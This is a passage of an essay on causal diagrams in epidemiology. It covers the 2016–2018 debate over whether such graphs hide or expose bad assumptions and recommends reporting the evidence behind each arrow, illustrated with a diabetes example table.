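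These reviews examined what authors wrote, not what readers understood, so they don't show how often readers make this mistake. Tennant and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a simpler task, counting the variables and arrows in each graph. A later check of their team's counts found errors for 56 of the 144 graphs (39%), nearly all in the number of arrows. After allowing for graph size, the error rate was 32% for graphs drawn with DAGitty and 50% for the others, though the team may have been more used to DAGitty's style. A casual reader is unlikely to notice which arrows are absent if trained researchers miscount the ones on the page.

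Researchers could easily test whether a causal graph makes a study more convincing. They could give people the same summary of a study, with or without the graph, and ask how strongly the study shows that the treatment works. If the graph raised people's confidence even when its caption stated that the arrows were assumptions, a clearer caption would not be enough to stop readers from taking the graph as a finding.

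People also rely on the standing of whoever presents a model. Freedman thought decision-makers liked path models because they seemed to answer important questions, and that academic use made the models respectable. He rejected the defence that a model is good if decision-makers find it useful, since they may find it useful only because they believe it. He also did not accept the reply that no model is perfect. A path model's conclusions depend so heavily on its assumptions that someone who does not believe the assumptions has no reason to believe the conclusions.

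### The dispute in epidemiology

Between 2016 and 2018, epidemiologists argued about whether causal graphs make such errors more or less likely. Krieger and Davey Smith (2016), in *The tale wagged by the DAG*, complained that "causal inference" had come to mean a single approach based on graphs and hypothetical interventions. They considered graphs useful but did not want them to determine which questions researchers ask. They also warned that analyses built on poor biological or social assumptions could lead to false conclusions and do harm. They proposed instead comparing rival explanations, using studies with different weaknesses.

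Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, replied that nobody claims a graph can replace knowledge of the subject. They called a causal graph "the result of the hard thinking, not a substitute for it". Researchers use the graph to make their prior knowledge explicit and to work out which analysis follows from it, which they often get wrong by intuition alone.

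One of their disagreements concerned a puzzle about smoking. Among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers did not. One possible explanation uses a graph in which smoking and birth defects both reduce birth weight, which makes birth weight a collider. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, something else must have made the baby small, and that cause may have been more dangerous than smoking.

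Krieger and Davey Smith objected that epidemiologists had used this graph to dismiss the puzzle as an artefact of method before anyone had shown that its explanation was true. Daniel and colleagues answered that the graph showed only that the explanation was possible, and that researchers had gone on to check whether hidden causes of plausible strength could produce the pattern. Both sides agree that a graph can suggest a bias but not show that it occurred, though they disagree about whether epidemiologists remembered this.

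Pearl (2018), in *Comments on "The Tale Wagged by the DAG"*, argued that wrong models are a problem for every method, and that graphs are the best protection against them. A graph shows its assumptions and makes their testable implications easy to find, so critics can quickly diagnose and repair it. Pearl added that the framework is as well protected from spurious causal inferences "as mathematics itself". That is true only of the framework's derivations, and the claim makes it easy for readers to mistake identified effects for established ones.

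Pearl's argument about criticism is stronger, and the diabetes example supports it. Krieger and Davey Smith could point to the missing arrow because the chapter printed the graph. If a paper had said only that it did not adjust for the mother's diabetes, they would first have had to guess why. Hope's diagram helped Freedman in the same way. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary by people who teach workshops on causal graphs, makes a similar point to researchers who fear they cannot draw a perfect graph. It agrees that nobody can, but argues that a carefully constructed graph at least reveals its assumptions and shows later researchers what to measure.

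But only readers who know the subject well enough can see what a published graph is missing. Pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B3, was once common in American institutions such as orphanages. Daniel and colleagues drew a single graph of all the historical explanations, including infection, contaminated food and vitamin deficiency. Krieger and Davey Smith replied that nobody could have drawn it at the time, because the early investigators thought only of infection and bad food. Any graph they drew would have made their assumptions clear but omitted the true cause.

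In their reply, Krieger and Davey Smith also wrote that researchers often draw graphs that happen to require exactly the data they already have, and that many published graphs reflect little knowledge of the subject. As evidence, they gave a handful of examples and invited readers to look through the 200 or more papers that cite DAGitty. The systematic reviews largely support them on reporting, since few of the published graphs came with cited evidence for their arrows. The reviews did not assess whether the graphs were right, so they cannot show how many reflected poor knowledge.

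The same figures suggest that researchers rarely use the advantages Pearl describes. Readers cannot criticise a graph they never see, and 38% of the articles in Tennant and colleagues' review made no graph available. Testable implications don't expose errors if nobody tests them. These are reasons to publish graphs with more information, not to hide the assumptions again. Whether drawing a graph leads to more accurate estimates is a separate question, which Tennant and colleagues describe as contested.

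### What to state about each arrow

The errors suggest four things that a paper should report about each pair of variables in its graph:

- **The claim and its grounds.** The grounds might be a trial, the order of events, a known mechanism or an expert's opinion. If there are none, the paper should admit it.
- **Where the evidence came from.** A correlation in the study's own data can suggest an arrow, but the same correlation cannot then confirm it.
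- **Whether the data could have contradicted the claim.** If they could, the paper should give the result of the test and how likely the test was to detect an error.
- **What happens to the estimate if the claim is wrong.** Some errors change nothing, and others reverse the conclusion.

Reviewers disagree about whether arrows need citations. Deng and Du treat missing citations as a gap in reporting. Tennant and colleagues consider citations for arrows arguably unnecessary, and recommend drawing an arrow between any two variables by default and justifying the omissions. This is a good rule for finding confounders, but drawing an arrow in one direction also assumes that the effect does not run the other way. The error in the CRP study was in an arrow that it included. An arrow therefore needs evidence for its direction and, if the paper reports how much of an effect passes along it, evidence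 that it exists.

For the diabetes graph, part of the record might look like this:

| Pair | In the graph | What would support this | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family income, mother's diabetes | arrow | Evidence that poverty raises the mother's risk | Adjusting for mother's diabetes does no harm |
| Mother's diabetes, low education | no arrow | Evidence that high blood sugar in pregnancy does not affect learning | The unadjusted estimate is too high |
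| Mother's diabetes, child's later diabetes | no arrow | Evidence that conditions in the womb do not raise the child's risk | The unadjusted estimate is too high |
| Family income, child's later diabetes | no arrow | Evidence that childhood poverty does not lead to diabetes in other ways, such as through diet | Income is a confounder, and the study needs data on it |

The last row may be the weakest part of the graph, although Krieger and Davey Smith do not mention it. Poor children often eat worse food than rich ones, so it would be surprising if family income did not affect diabetes in other ways. Writing down the reason for each omission makes such a gap hard to miss.

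A full record of a graph's assumptions would be long, since a typical published graph has 66 pairs of variables. But the order of events settles the direction of many arrows, and a paper can put the complete list in an appendix. The main text needs only the assumptions that would change the result if they were false. The most important of these should also appear wherever the result does, including the abstract: "If diabetes in pregnancy does not affect a child's schooling, and family income affects diabetes only through education, then low education raises the risk of diabetes by this amount."
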